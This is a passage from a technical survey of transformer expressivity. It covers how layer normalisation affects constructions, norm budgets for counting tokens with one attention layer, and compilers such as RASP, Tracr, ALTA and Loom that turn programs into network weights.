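Subtracting the mean makes every key perpendicular to the vector of ones, so a query parallel to that vector gives all keys a score of zero and averages over them equally. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer model, again with eight coordinates, to find the most frequent symbol in a string. The model learned such queries when it had mean subtraction. Without it, the model still solved the task but needed three times as many training steps.

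This second effect doesn't help a designer, because setting $W_Q = 0$ already produces an exact average. The evidence for the effect is about what is easy to learn. Brody and colleagues add that both effects matter mainly in small models, since in high dimensions a key rarely lies inside the region spanned by the others.

### Amplifying small differences

The parity network used normalisation to turn one tiny number into a clear bit. The same can be done for a whole vector at once. Suppose the mean is zero and every coordinate is at least $\delta$ in size. Yang and colleagues first clip each coordinate to $\pm\delta$ with

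$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\delta) - \delta .$$

Normalisation then turns every coordinate into exactly 1 or −1. For example, if 501 of 1,001 bits are 1s, the fractions of 1s and 0s differ by 1/1,001, but the network can turn this difference into a 1. If $1/n$ is available in the residual stream, the layer can use it as $\delta$, so the same weights work at every length, which a ramp with fixed weights cannot achieve.

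The method applies to the whole vector, so it destroys every other magnitude stored there. It also fits post-norm better than pre-norm, because a post-norm feed-forward layer can replace $x$ with its clipped version before the normalisation, while a pre-norm layer usually cannot cancel the old values exactly. With projected pre-norm, a later layer could normalise only the clipped coordinates.

### What a positive constant changes

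A positive $\varepsilon$ limits this amplification, as it does in the parity network. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) notes that the original definition of layer normalisation had no such constant. With a typical value of $10^{-5}$, a vector of coordinates $\pm\delta$ normalises to $\pm\delta/\sqrt{\delta^2 + 10^{-5}}$:

| $\delta$ | After one normalisation | After two |
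|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9995 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.953 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0032 | 0.707 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00003 | 0.010 |

Each normalisation can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about 316 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. Repeating the normalisation lets a construction work on longer inputs, but a fixed number of layers still works only up to some length.

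The layer-norm hash also becomes dependent on length. At position $i$, the vector for a count of 3 has a variance of $5/i^2$. As the variance falls towards $\varepsilon$, the normalised vector gets shorter and its score falls. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and the address 3, a matching entry at position 55 scores less than an entry for the address 4 at position 10. Multiplying the vector by a large constant before normalisation delays this failure to later positions. Because of $\varepsilon$, the guarantee that every distinct key can be selected also no longer holds for keys with very small variance.

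Constant-variance codes still work when $\varepsilon$ is positive. The divisor changes from $\sigma$ to $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, which is also a known number, so the gain $\gamma$ can cancel it. The bracket checker still works too, because it depends only on signs. A positive $\varepsilon$ also preserves some information about scale. The first coordinates of the two vectors at the start of this section now differ by only about one millionth, so using that difference would require very large weights.

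### How recent proofs treat normalisation

Theorists handle layer normalisation in different ways. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave it out of their definition of a transformer and warn that its effect on expressivity depends on how it is modelled. Svete and colleagues include it in their definition but ignore it in most of their constructions. When they use the layer-norm hash, they assume the network can normalise parts of a vector separately. For the other constructions, they refer to the four-coordinate codes above.

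Those codes keep the residual stream at a constant variance, as pre-norm and post-norm require. In the formal definition of Svete and colleagues, the network instead normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, so a designer using the codes there would also have to control the variance of each update.

The upper bounds are easier to extend to transformers with layer normalisation. At fixed precision, a vector of constant width has only finitely many possible values, so a lookup table can replace the normalisation. At growing precision, TC$^0$ circuits can carry out the necessary additions, divisions and square roots. Adding normalisation therefore doesn't let a transformer compute functions outside these circuit classes.

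*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that decoder layers with and without normalisation can simulate each other, for both pre-norm and post-norm. Its activations take values in a finite number format instead of the real numbers, and a feed-forward layer replaces the normalisation. This doesn't contradict the proof that no ReLU layer can undo normalisation on a whole interval, because a finite format contains no intervals of real numbers.

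The equivalence concerns what some network can compute, possibly with additional layers, so it does not help a designer whose depth and width are fixed. A table for the normalisation of twelve 16-bit coordinates would need $2^{192}$ entries, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$. Such a designer has to choose codes that can still be decoded after the existing normalisation.

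## A worked case: counting tokens with one attention layer

Keeping the task fixed and changing one part of the network at a time makes it easier to see what softmax, normalisation and the output layer each contribute. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) uses counting the spaces in a text as the task, and works out how large the weights of a single attention layer must be to count correctly up to a maximum length $L$.

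### The model and its norm budget

The input consists of $n$ spaces and $m$ letters, followed by a boundary symbol #, with $n + m \le L$. All letters share one embedding. The network has one attention head, with no feed-forward layer, position encoding or residual connection, and its query, key and value matrices are the identity. The designer therefore chooses only four vectors of length $d$: the embeddings $e_s$, $e_\ell$ and $e_\#$ for space, letter and boundary, and a read-out vector $w$. The boundary position attends to the whole input and produces a vector $h(n,m)$. The read-out is a *regression*, meaning that it predicts a single number, $w \cdot h(n,m)$, which a final step rounds to the nearest integer. The rounded count is always right if the prediction's error stays below ½ on every allowed input.

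The *norm budget* is the smallest $B$ such that suitable weights exist with none of the vectors longer than $B$. It matters in practice because number formats limit the size of stored values and some training methods limit the length of weight vectors.

### Linear attention counts exactly

Linear attention uses the scores themselves as attention weights, so

$$h(n,m) = n\,c_s e_s + m\,c_\ell e_\ell + c_\# e_\# ,$$

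where $c_s = e_s \cdot e_\# / \sqrt d$ is the score of a space, and $c_\ell$ and $c_\#$ are the corresponding scores for a letter and the boundary. Let $f_1, f_2, f_3$ be coordinate unit vectors. For $d = 16$ the weights can be

$$e_\# = \sqrt2 f_1, \quad e_s = \sqrt2 (f_1 + f_2), \quad e_\ell = \sqrt2 (f_1 + f_3), \quad w = \sqrt2 f_2 .$$

A space has a score of $2/4 = 1/2$, and $w \cdot e_s = 2$, so each space adds 1 to the prediction. The letters and the boundary add nothing, because $w$ is perpendicular to their embeddings. With real-number arithmetic, the prediction is exact for every input length, and no vector is longer than 2.

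### Softmax compresses the counts

Softmax divides by the total attention weight, which grows with every token. Let $\gamma = e^{c_\# - c_s}$ be the weight on the boundary relative to one space. On strings without letters, the prediction is

$$f(n) = \frac{n\alpha + \gamma r}{n + \gamma}, \qquad \alpha = w \cdot e_s, \quad r = w \cdot e_\# .$$

No finite weights make this exact. A correct answer at $n = 0$ requires $r = 0$, and a correct answer at any other $n$ then requires $\alpha = n + \gamma$, which cannot hold for both $n = 1$ and $n = 2$.

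An argument about three counts shows how large the error must be. Suppose the prediction is off by at most $\delta$ at the counts 0, $j$ and $L$. The prediction at $j$ is a weighted average of the other two:

$$f(j) = (1-t)\,f(0) + t\,f(L), \qquad t = \frac{j}{L} \cdot \frac{L+\gamma}{j+\gamma} .$$

With evenly spaced predictions, $t$ would be $j/L$. It is larger because the first few spaces move the prediction further than later ones do. Since $f(0) \ge -\delta$ and $f(L) \ge L - \delta$, the prediction at $j$ is at least $tL - \delta$. It also has to be at most $j + \delta$, so

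$$\delta \ge \frac{j(L-j)}{2(j+\gamma)} .$$

For $L = 10$ and $j = 5$, this is $12.5/(5+\gamma)$, which is below ½ only if $\gamma$ exceeds 20. In general, $\gamma$ has to grow like $L^2$.

A simple construction with three mutually perpendicular embeddings achieves this growth. The letter embedding has length 1, the boundary embedding has length $d^{1/4}\sqrt{\log\gamma}$, and the space embedding has length $\sqrt\gamma$. The read-out $w$ is equal to the space embedding.

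Spaces and letters then have a score of 0 and the boundary has a score of $\log\gamma$, which gives the prediction

$$\hat y(n,m) = \frac{\gamma n}{n + m + \gamma} .$$

The error is largest for a string of $L$ spaces, where it is $L^2/(L+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 2L^2$ this is always just below ½. For $L = 10$ and $\gamma = 200$, the layer gives these results:

| Spaces $n$ | Letters $m$ | Prediction | Rounded |
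|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.878 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.762 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.524 | 10 |
| 11 | 0 | 10.427 | 10 (wrong) |

The last string is one token too long for these weights. With $\gamma = 100$, the layer would already fail at ten spaces, predicting 9.09. Choosing $w$ so that the layer overcounts slightly in the middle of the range and undercounts at the end reduces the $\gamma$ needed for $L = 10$ to about 34.

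When $\gamma = 200$, ten spaces receive less than 5 per cent of the attention, and the boundary receives the rest. Selecting a token requires giving it a high score, but counting works best when the counted tokens have little weight, because the denominator then hardly changes as the count grows. The read-out must therefore magnify small differences. Its factor $\alpha = w \cdot e_s$ must be of order $L^2$, so if $w$ and $e_s$ split this factor equally, each needs a length of order $L$.

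### The segment and the arc

For strings without letters, $h$ lies $n/(n+\gamma)$ of the way along the line segment from $e_\#$ to $e_s$. A large $\gamma$ keeps the points for all counts near the start of the segment, where they are almost evenly spaced.

Normalising the attention output puts the counts on a circular arc instead. (Shaffy and colleagues call this post-normalisation, although there is no residual connection to add first.) The softmax denominator divides every coordinate by the same number, so normalisation cancels it. If all coordinates of the letter embedding are equal, subtracting the mean removes the letters too. The result is

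$$\sqrt d\; \frac{A + nC}{\lVert A + nC \rVert} ,$$

where $A$ is the centred boundary embedding and $C$ is the centred space embedding divided by $\gamma$. If $A$ and $C$ are perpendicular and $\omega$ is the ratio of their lengths, the angle along the arc is $\arctan(\omega n)$. A read-out in the direction of $C$ with length $1/(\omega\sqrt d)$ then predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{n}{\sqrt{1 + (\omega n)^2}}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \hat y = \frac{n}{1 + n/\gamma}$$

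on the segment. The small ratio $\omega n$ enters the divisor squared, while $n/\gamma$ enters it directly, so the arc stays nearly straight for longer. For $L = 10$, setting $\omega = L^{-3/2} \approx 0.032$ gives 9.535 at ten spaces, about as accurate as the segment with $\gamma = 200$. But the read-out now needs a magnification of only $1/\omega \approx 32$. In general, the arc needs a magnification of order $L^{3/2}$ and the segment one of order $L^2$.

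The arc does not give exact counts either. Without a learned shift, the prediction has the form $(a + bn)/r_n$, where $r_n$ is the length of $A + nC$. Correct answers at $n = 0, 1, 2, 3$ require $a = 0$ and $r_1 = r_2 = r_3 = b$. But $r_n^2$ is quadratic in $n$, so it can take the same value three times only if it is constant, which means $C = 0$ and the vector does not depend on $n$. Exact weights exist if the count never exceeds 2. A learned shift does not make exact counting possible for $L \ge 4$.

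### Why the budgets differ

The budget depends on how much magnification the geometry requires and how many vectors can share it. After *bare* normalisation, which has no learned gain or shift, the vector always has length $\sqrt d$, so longer embeddings do not help and $w$ alone has to provide the full magnification of $L^{3/2}$. A learned gain can share the magnification with $w$, and each then needs a length of order only $L^{3/4}$.

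In pre-normalisation, the network normalises the embeddings before attention, and the counts stay on a segment. With bare normalisation and identity matrices, every score lies between $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed $e^{2\sqrt d}$. Since $\gamma$ must grow like $L^2$, no weights, however large, can count beyond a length of order $e^{\sqrt d}$. For $d = 16$, the bounds put this cap somewhere between 38 and 110. A learned gain removes the cap by lengthening the normalised vectors, and the budget is again of order $L$.

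The last column below gives the longest vector in a simple construction for $L = 1{,}000$ and $d = 16$. The constants are not optimal.

| Attention | Normalisation | Growth of the budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | none | constant | 2 |
| softmax | after attention, learned gain | $L^{3/4}$ | 106 |
| softmax | before attention, learned gain | $L$ | 841 |
| softmax | none | $L$ | 1,414 |
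| softmax | after attention, bare | $L^{3/2}$ | 7,906 |
| softmax | before attention, bare | infinite beyond the cap | impossible |

Shaffy and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, so no choice of weights can improve on these growth rates. Normalisation discards the magnitude that contains the count, but combined with a learned gain after attention, it gives the smallest budget of any softmax version.

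The exponents depend on how the weights are divided up, since a trainable value matrix could do part of the magnification. The cap is even more specific to this model, because trainable query and key matrices remove it. For $d = 4{,}096$ it would be around $10^{27}$ tokens anyway. The results also assume that the constant $\varepsilon$ in the normalisation is zero. With a positive $\varepsilon$, the softmax denominator would not cancel completely.

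### One score per count

A *classification* read-out gives each possible count $c$ its own vector $w_c$ and bias $b_c$, and selects the count with the highest score. This standard is easier to meet because the counts only have to stay distinguishable, even if softmax spaces them unevenly.

Without normalisation and with perpendicular unit embeddings, the vectors $w_c = (\gamma c\, e_s - \tfrac12 c^2 e_\#)/L^2$ with zero biases give count $c$ the score

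$$\frac{\gamma}{L^2(n+m+\gamma)}\left(cn - \frac{c^2}{2}\right) .$$

The expression in brackets is half the score in the quadratic look-up, so it is highest at $c = n$. The factor in front depends on the input but is the same for every count, so it does not change which count scores highest. This construction is correct for every allowed input in real arithmetic, and its vectors do not get longer as $L$ grows. Similar constructions work for every placement of normalisation, including bare pre-normalisation, where the cap disappears.

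The classifier needs more storage than the regression read-out. For $L = 1{,}000$ and $d = 16$, it has 17,017 numbers, while the regression read-out has 16. Lower precision cannot remove this difference in size, because two counts with identical vectors and biases would always tie. The classifier also needs more precision as $L$ grows, because the smallest gap between the best score and the next shrinks in proportion to $1/L^3$. The gap is about $6 \times 10^{-4}$ for $L = 10$ but $6 \times 10^{-10}$ for $L = 1{,}000$, so a small rounding error can change the answer.

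### What training found

Shaffy and colleagues trained both read-outs with $d = 16$ and bare normalisation after attention, using L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss. They checked every allowed input. The regression models counted correctly at every input length tested, up to 1,000, but their read-out vectors varied widely in length. At $L = 300$, one run ended with a vector of length about 1,300, almost exactly as in the construction, while the other two ended above 700,000. The squared error keeps falling as the arc shrinks, so training can continue long after rounding gives the correct count.

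The classifiers counted correctly in all runs up to $L = 300$ and in one of three at $L = 1{,}000$. Their class vectors stayed shorter than 7, as the theory allows, but training succeeded only with an extra trainable number that multiplied all the scores. This number does not affect which count scores highest, so the reported lengths exclude it. When the class vectors are multiplied by it, the length of the longest grows from about 25,000 at $L = 100$ to 800,000 at $L = 1{,}000$. Bounded weights can therefore give the right count the highest score, but this training method needed large weights to learn to do so.

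In another experiment, the team limited every vector to a length $B$ and looked for the longest $L$ at which a trained regression model still passed. Each cell gives the length reached in training, followed by the length that the best construction guarantees:

| $B$ | No normalisation | Bare, after attention | Learned gain, after attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 / 15 | 20 / 11 | 100 / 43 |
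| 100 | 100 / 169 | 100 / 54 | 2,000 / 928 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,705 | 500 / 251 | 10,000 / 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 / 5,120 | 1,000 / 524 | 10,000 / 86,535 |

For budgets up to 1,000, the fitted exponents were 1.00 without normalisation and 0.68 with bare normalisation, close to the predicted 1 and ⅔. With a learned gain, the fitted exponent was 1.00, below the predicted 4/3. The gap does not refute the theorem, because the construction shows that weights for longer inputs exist. The trained models exceeded the construction at small budgets and fell short of it at large ones, which lowered the fitted exponent. All three exponents are rough because the tested lengths were far apart.

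Ordinary gradient descent did worse. With the Adam optimiser and the model without normalisation, only one of six runs for $L = 250$ rounded every input correctly after 20 million updates. The vectors soon became long enough, but $\gamma$ grew much more slowly.

Large language models show some similar patterns, possibly for different reasons. In Qwen3-4B, Shaffy and colleagues found that the internal vectors for neighbouring counts between 91 and 100 were less than half as far apart as those between 1 and 10. The one-layer model's geometry does not explain this crowding, because every prompt contained 256 items, and with a fixed total the one-layer model without normalisation can space its counts evenly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied a language model's count of the characters in a line. These counts also lie on a curve, but the model forms the curve by adding the outputs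 of several heads, and in the first layer each head's outputs lie nearly on a straight line. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few slips, and then failed abruptly. Another frontier model counted up to 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

### Why earlier studies reached different conclusions

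Three earlier studies of counting identified different obstacles. Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, blamed softmax and layer normalisation. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, attributed the difficulty to vocabularies larger than the vector length $d$. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, gave one-layer networks that count perfectly and found that the main question was how many hidden units they need. Their assumptions differ in several ways:

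| Study | Input lengths | Symbols to count | Reference token | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouellette and colleagues | varying | 10 colours | none | rounded number |
| Yehudai and colleagues | fixed in the constructions | any number | mark on the last token, in one construction | feed-forward layer |
| Behrens and colleagues | fixed, usually 10 | usually 32 | optional boundary token | feed-forward layer, one score per count |
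| Shaffy and colleagues | all up to $L$ | one | boundary token | linear, either type |

Ouellette and colleagues trained a single layer on coloured grids of up to 6 × 6 cells to report, for each cell, how many cells have the same colour. The standard layer was right on about 25 to 32 per cent of grids of any size. A version without softmax and normalisation, and with a simpler feed-forward part, was always right, even on grids of 100 × 100. The standard layer fails because softmax gives each of $N$ matching cells a weight of $1/N$, so the weights sum to 1 whatever $N$ is.

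That argument assumes there is no reference token. A boundary token with weight $\gamma$ changes the sum from 1 to $N/(N+\gamma)$, which depends on $N$. Yehudai and colleagues similarly argue that a transformer without position information cannot count in strings of varying length, because repeating a whole string doubles the counts but leaves every average unchanged. A boundary token that occurs only once avoids this problem too.

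When Ouellette and colleagues restored normalisation after attention but still left out softmax, accuracy fell from 99.97 per cent on 6 × 6 grids to 46 per cent on 12 × 12. This fits the later theory, in which normalising after linear attention makes it inexact, so any given weights work only up to some length.

Yehudai and colleagues assume a fixed length in their first construction. If $d$ is at least the size of the vocabulary, each symbol can have its own coordinate, and uniform attention returns the exact fraction of each symbol. Multiplying by the known length gives the count. A fixed length would also make the softmax layer of Shaffy and colleagues exact. If $n + m$ were always 10, the denominator would always be $10 + \gamma$, and a read-out factor of 210 instead of 200 would return $n$.

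When there are more symbols than coordinates, the fractions interfere with one another. The alternative is to attend only to the tokens that match the last one, which gives the marked last token a weight close to $1/c$ for a count of $c$. A feed-forward layer then has to compute the reciprocal. A ReLU layer needs a number of hidden units proportional to the length, because the curve $1/x$ requires a new linear piece every few counts. Yehudai and colleagues also prove that crowded embeddings force some weights to grow, because two symbols must then have nearly the same vector, even though replacing one with the other can change the right answer from 0 to the full length. Shaffy and colleagues use only three embeddings, so crowding is not an issue, and their weights have to grow because the read-out is linear.

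Behrens and colleagues avoid weights that grow by using a separate score for each count. The boundary token's embedding is the sum of all the symbol embeddings, and a single hidden unit measures how much attention that token receives. For strings of length 10 over 32 symbols, the unit outputs 6.84 for a count of 1, 6.22 for 2, 3.99 for 9 and 3.82 for 10. The steps are very uneven, but the output layer only has to assign an interval to each count. Without a boundary token, their softmax construction needs one hidden unit per symbol.

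Behrens and colleagues also found networks that counted almost perfectly with fewer coordinates than symbols, whereas Yehudai and colleagues report steadily rising errors in that case. Much of the difference comes from string length. The strings in the first study allow only ten possible counts, so the correct count can still score highest despite some interference, while Yehudai and colleagues trained on strings of 50 to 200 tokens. Behrens and colleagues also wrote down weights that need only four coordinates for 32 symbols, using very large attention scores, but training never found such a solution.

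## Programs compiled into new transformers and run

Researchers have run only a few of the constructions described so far. A compiler makes running them routine by turning a short program into the weights of a working network. The networks in this section are all new and contain only what the compiler or designer put there. The next section covers insertion into existing language models.

### RASP

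*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), a programming language that offers only operations a transformer layer can perform. RASP works on sequences with one value per position. An elementwise operation changes each position's value separately, as a feed-forward layer does. The operation `select` compares every pair of positions and returns a grid of yes-or-no entries, and `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. The operation `selector_width` counts how many positions each position selects.

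Three lines are enough to compute, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1, the second selects the current position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over that selection.

The original software works out how many layers and heads a program needs, but not the weights, which Weiss and colleagues left out of scope. They tested the predicted sizes by training transformers. One task was to report, for each symbol, how many different symbols occur as often as it does. The RASP program needs two layers of two heads, and trained transformers of that size averaged 99.0 per cent accuracy. The average was 73.5 per cent with one head per layer and 40.5 per cent with a single layer. However, accuracy on sorting hardly fell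 when they removed one of its two layers, apparently because a network can sort a small alphabet by counting each letter. A RASP program therefore gives an upper bound on the size a task requires, which can be loose.

### One program through Tracr

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) presented *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into all the weights of a decoder-only transformer. It first represents the program as a graph and lists every value each variable can take, which is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and maximum length in advance. It then translates each operation into an attention or feed-forward block, assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices.

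For the program above, the residual stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input: one-hot codes for the symbol and the position, and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first line becomes a feed-forward look-up table from symbols to 0 or 1. The other two lines become one attention head, whose scores before scaling are

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

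Each row belongs to a querying position and each column to a key. The first column is a compulsory start symbol. Its score of ½ makes it the default: it receives the attention only if no other position is selected, a case that RASP allows but softmax cannot represent by itself. Tracr multiplies all the scores by 100. On the input x, a, c, x, the network computes the following:

| Token | start | x | a | c | x |
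|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scores when c is the query | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Attention weights | 6 × 10⁻²³ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| `frac_prevs` | – | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

The leaked attention weights are far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so softmax behaves like average-hard attention. The program needs only one head and one feed-forward block, but the network has two layers because each layer starts with attention and the program starts with an elementwise operation. The first attention sublayer and the last feed-forward sublayer do nothing.

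For counting, the start symbol has a score of 1 instead of ½, so it always shares the attention equally with the $w$ selected positions and gets a weight of $1/(1+w)$. A feed-forward layer then recovers $w$ from this fraction. The counting networks of the previous section also rely on a reference token to recover a count from softmax attention.

### What Tracr assumes

Tracr's networks have no layer normalisation, which in the example would divide each position by a number that depends on `is_x` and make the averages wrong. The compiler also requires the queries and keys to be one-hot codes. It builds numerical functions from linear pieces fitted to the expected values, so a compiled network is guaranteed to work only on inputs up to the chosen length.

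Full RASP lets a programmer combine selections with "and" and "or", but Tracr does not. Adding the scores of two selections gives 2 where both apply, 1 where one applies and 0 elsewhere. A start symbol with a score of $\tfrac32$ implements "and". For "or", the positions that score 1 and 2 should receive equal attention, but after scaling by 100 their weights differ by a factor of $e^{100}$. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the two selections store their inputs in separate coordinates, no other choice of scores avoids this problem, except for very restricted selections. A programmer can merge the variables into pairs beforehand, but the number of possible values is then the product of the numbers for each variable.

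Despite these restrictions, the team compiled programs for every task in the original RASP paper, including sorting and checking brackets. Running them showed that the pieces work together in actual computer arithmetic, which a separate proof about each piece does not establish. These runs don't show whether training would produce anything similar.

### Compiled models as known answers

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr mainly to test interpretability methods, which try to explain how a network computes its output. It is hard to tell whether a method has succeeded on a trained network, because nobody knows the right explanation. Tracr compiles a network from a known program, so a researcher can give the method only the weights and compare its answer with that program. Arthur Conmy and colleagues did this in 2023 for a method that automatically finds the components responsible for a behaviour.

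Larger collections followed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists one set of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs with their compiled transformers. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trains a second network to translate transformer weights back into RASP. It uses the compiler to generate many pairs of programs and weights as training data.

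Passing such a test is weak evidence that a method will work on a language model. Each variable in a compiled network has its own coordinates, so a method can succeed by reading the variables one at a time. Trained networks usually store more features than they have coordinates, in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues therefore call these tests a minimum bar.

They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer coordinates, keeping all other weights fixed. The x-counting network worked as well with 6 coordinates as with 14. A sorting network also remained almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. It seemed to store each symbol's target position as a single number instead of a one-hot code, so the source program no longer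 reliably described how the network worked.

### ALTA: loops and sparse rules

RASP has no loops, and Tracr's look-up tables grow quickly when a function has several inputs. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with a new language and compiler. An ALTA program describes one layer, and the compiled network applies that layer repeatedly, either a set number of times or until a chosen variable indicates that the computation is finished.

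Its parity program shows how this works. Each position holds a parity bit, which starts as the input bit, and a marker for whether it is final. At first only the first position is final. In each layer, every position looks at its left neighbour. If the neighbour is final and the position itself is not, it adds the neighbour's parity to its own and becomes final. For the string 101:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
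|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, final | 0 | 1 |
| After one layer | 1, final | 1, final | 1 |
| After two layers | 1, final | 1, final | 0, final |

A string of length $N$ takes $N-1$ layers, but if the program finds the neighbour by relative position, the same finite set of weights works for every length. Unlike the parity network of Chiang and Cholak, such a network does not need more precise numbers as the string grows.

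The feed-forward part of a transformer compiled with ALTA stores the program as rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that variable to this value", with one hidden unit per rule. This matters most for SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands such as "jump twice" into action sequences. The ALTA program for SCAN parses the command into a tree, then walks through it to write the actions. Its variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The network answered every SCAN example correctly, using up to 512 layers. Another program adds two whole numbers in $N+2$ layers, where $N$ is the number of digits in the longer one. It correctly added all sampled pairs of numbers with 1 to 50 digits.

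ALTA's networks also leave out layer normalisation, and their feed-forward part can have four layers instead of the usual two. The compiled network matches the program only approximately, because a scaling constant determines how close softmax comes to an exact selection. The runs on SCAN and on long sums therefore test whether small numerical errors stay harmless over hundreds of layers, which cannot be tested with the symbolic program alone.

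### Training with and without execution traces

Because ALTA produces both a program and a network, it can also be used to test directly whether training can find a known solution. Shaw and colleagues used three parity programs: the one above with relative positions, the same one with absolute positions, and a one-layer program that counts the 1s and looks up whether the count is odd. All three compiled networks were perfectly accurate. They then trained networks on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits.

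One group of networks was trained on *execution traces*, which record every variable before and after each sublayer. Only the feed-forward weights were trained, and the compiler set all the other weights.

| Program behind the traces | Result on longer strings |
|---|---|
| Step by step, absolute positions | fails |
| Step by step, relative positions | works at every length tested |
| Count and look up | works only with at most 20 ones |

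These results arise because the training data can leave some weights undetermined. Shaw and colleagues call a program *minimal* for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change an output on that set. They prove that if a program isn't minimal, the compiled network contains weights that can change freely without changing the output on any training example. Training strings of up to 20 bits never use position 21 or a count of 21, so they don't constrain the weights for these cases. The relative program uses the same few rules at every position, and short strings are enough to determine them all.

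Networks trained only on inputs and answers behaved like the counting program. They handled some longer strings, but not strings with more 1s than any in training. The networks seem to learn the solution that needs the fewest layers, even when it has more rules. The minimal counting program has 31 rules, while the minimal relative program has 7. Trained networks with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers also generalised poorly on SCAN, although the compiled program shows that a good solution exists for a similar architecture.

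### A transformer in a loop as a computer

Tracr and ALTA produce a new network for every program. A more general design puts an *interpreter* into the weights, so that one network can run any program it receives as input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) gives such weights for a computer with a single instruction, SUBLEQ. The instruction takes three addresses, A, B and C. It subtracts the number at A from the number at B, stores the result at B, and jumps to the instruction at C if the result is zero or negative. With unlimited memory, this is enough to run any computer program.

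The input consists of the program, the memory, and a scratchpad that includes a *program counter*, the address of the next instruction. One pass through nine layers with two heads carries out one instruction, and an outer loop feeds the output back in as the next input. The number of layers therefore does not depend on the program's length or running time.

To read from memory, the network encodes addresses as strings of 1s and −1s and compares them by dot product. The scratchpad's pointer matches both the addressed position and itself, so the head returns the average of their contents. If the scratchpad holds 3 and the addressed cell holds 7, the head returns 5, and a feed-forward layer computes $2 \cdot 5 - 3 = 7$. This is exact with hard attention. Softmax introduces an error, which the proof omits because larger scores can make it as small as desired. In a loop, each step's error carries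 into the next input, so a machine that runs for thousands of steps needs a way to remove it.

Later versions show that parts of the design are optional. The preprint *ALTA* (2024) contains a SUBLEQ interpreter that takes three layers per instruction and lets programs modify their own instructions, which Giannou and colleagues did not allow. The preprint supports it with unit tests on simple programs. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) constructs a 23-layer ReLU network that executes SUBLEQ in a loop without any attention. Attention is therefore a convenient but unnecessary way to look up addresses, and the unlimited running time comes from the loop.

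### Loom

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) turns this design into a machine that runs programs compiled from a subset of C. The machine has 22 instructions and eight layers. It needs fewer layers than the SUBLEQ machine of Giannou and colleagues because it treats every instruction as a subtraction. To add $c$ to $b$, an early layer prepares $-c$, and the arithmetic layer computes $b - (-c)$. To copy $c$, the arithmetic layer computes $c - 0$. The remaining layers fetch the instruction, read and write memory, choose the next instruction, and clean up errors.

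Subtraction takes a single feed-forward layer. To find the result's bit with place value $P$, the layer computes the difference $D$ between the two numbers' remainders on division by $2P$. The bit is 1 exactly when

$$-P \le D \le -1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad P \le D \le 2P - 1 .$$

For $5 - 3$ and $P = 2$, the remainders are 1 and 3, so $D = -2$ and the bit is 1. $D$ is 0 when $P = 1$ and 2 when $P = 4$, so both of those bits are 0 and the answer is binary 010, or 2. Since $D$ is always a whole number, six ReLU units can test these ranges exactly. Turkcan proved this and checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

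Loom multiplies the scores by 10 before applying softmax. Two different addresses differ in at least one bit, which lowers the raw score by at least 2 and the scaled score by at least 20. A wrong position therefore gets at most about two billionths of the right one's weight. After each instruction, the last layer removes small errors by moving every stored value within 0.1 of 1 or −1 back to exactly 1 or −1, a step the earlier proof did not need.

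The default version stores 928 instructions and 64 eight-bit numbers in a 155 × 1,024 matrix. This version has 4.7 million parameters, nearly all zero. It omits layer normalisation and the causal mask, and it has a separate column of feed-forward biases for each position, whereas an ordinary transformer uses the same biases at every position.

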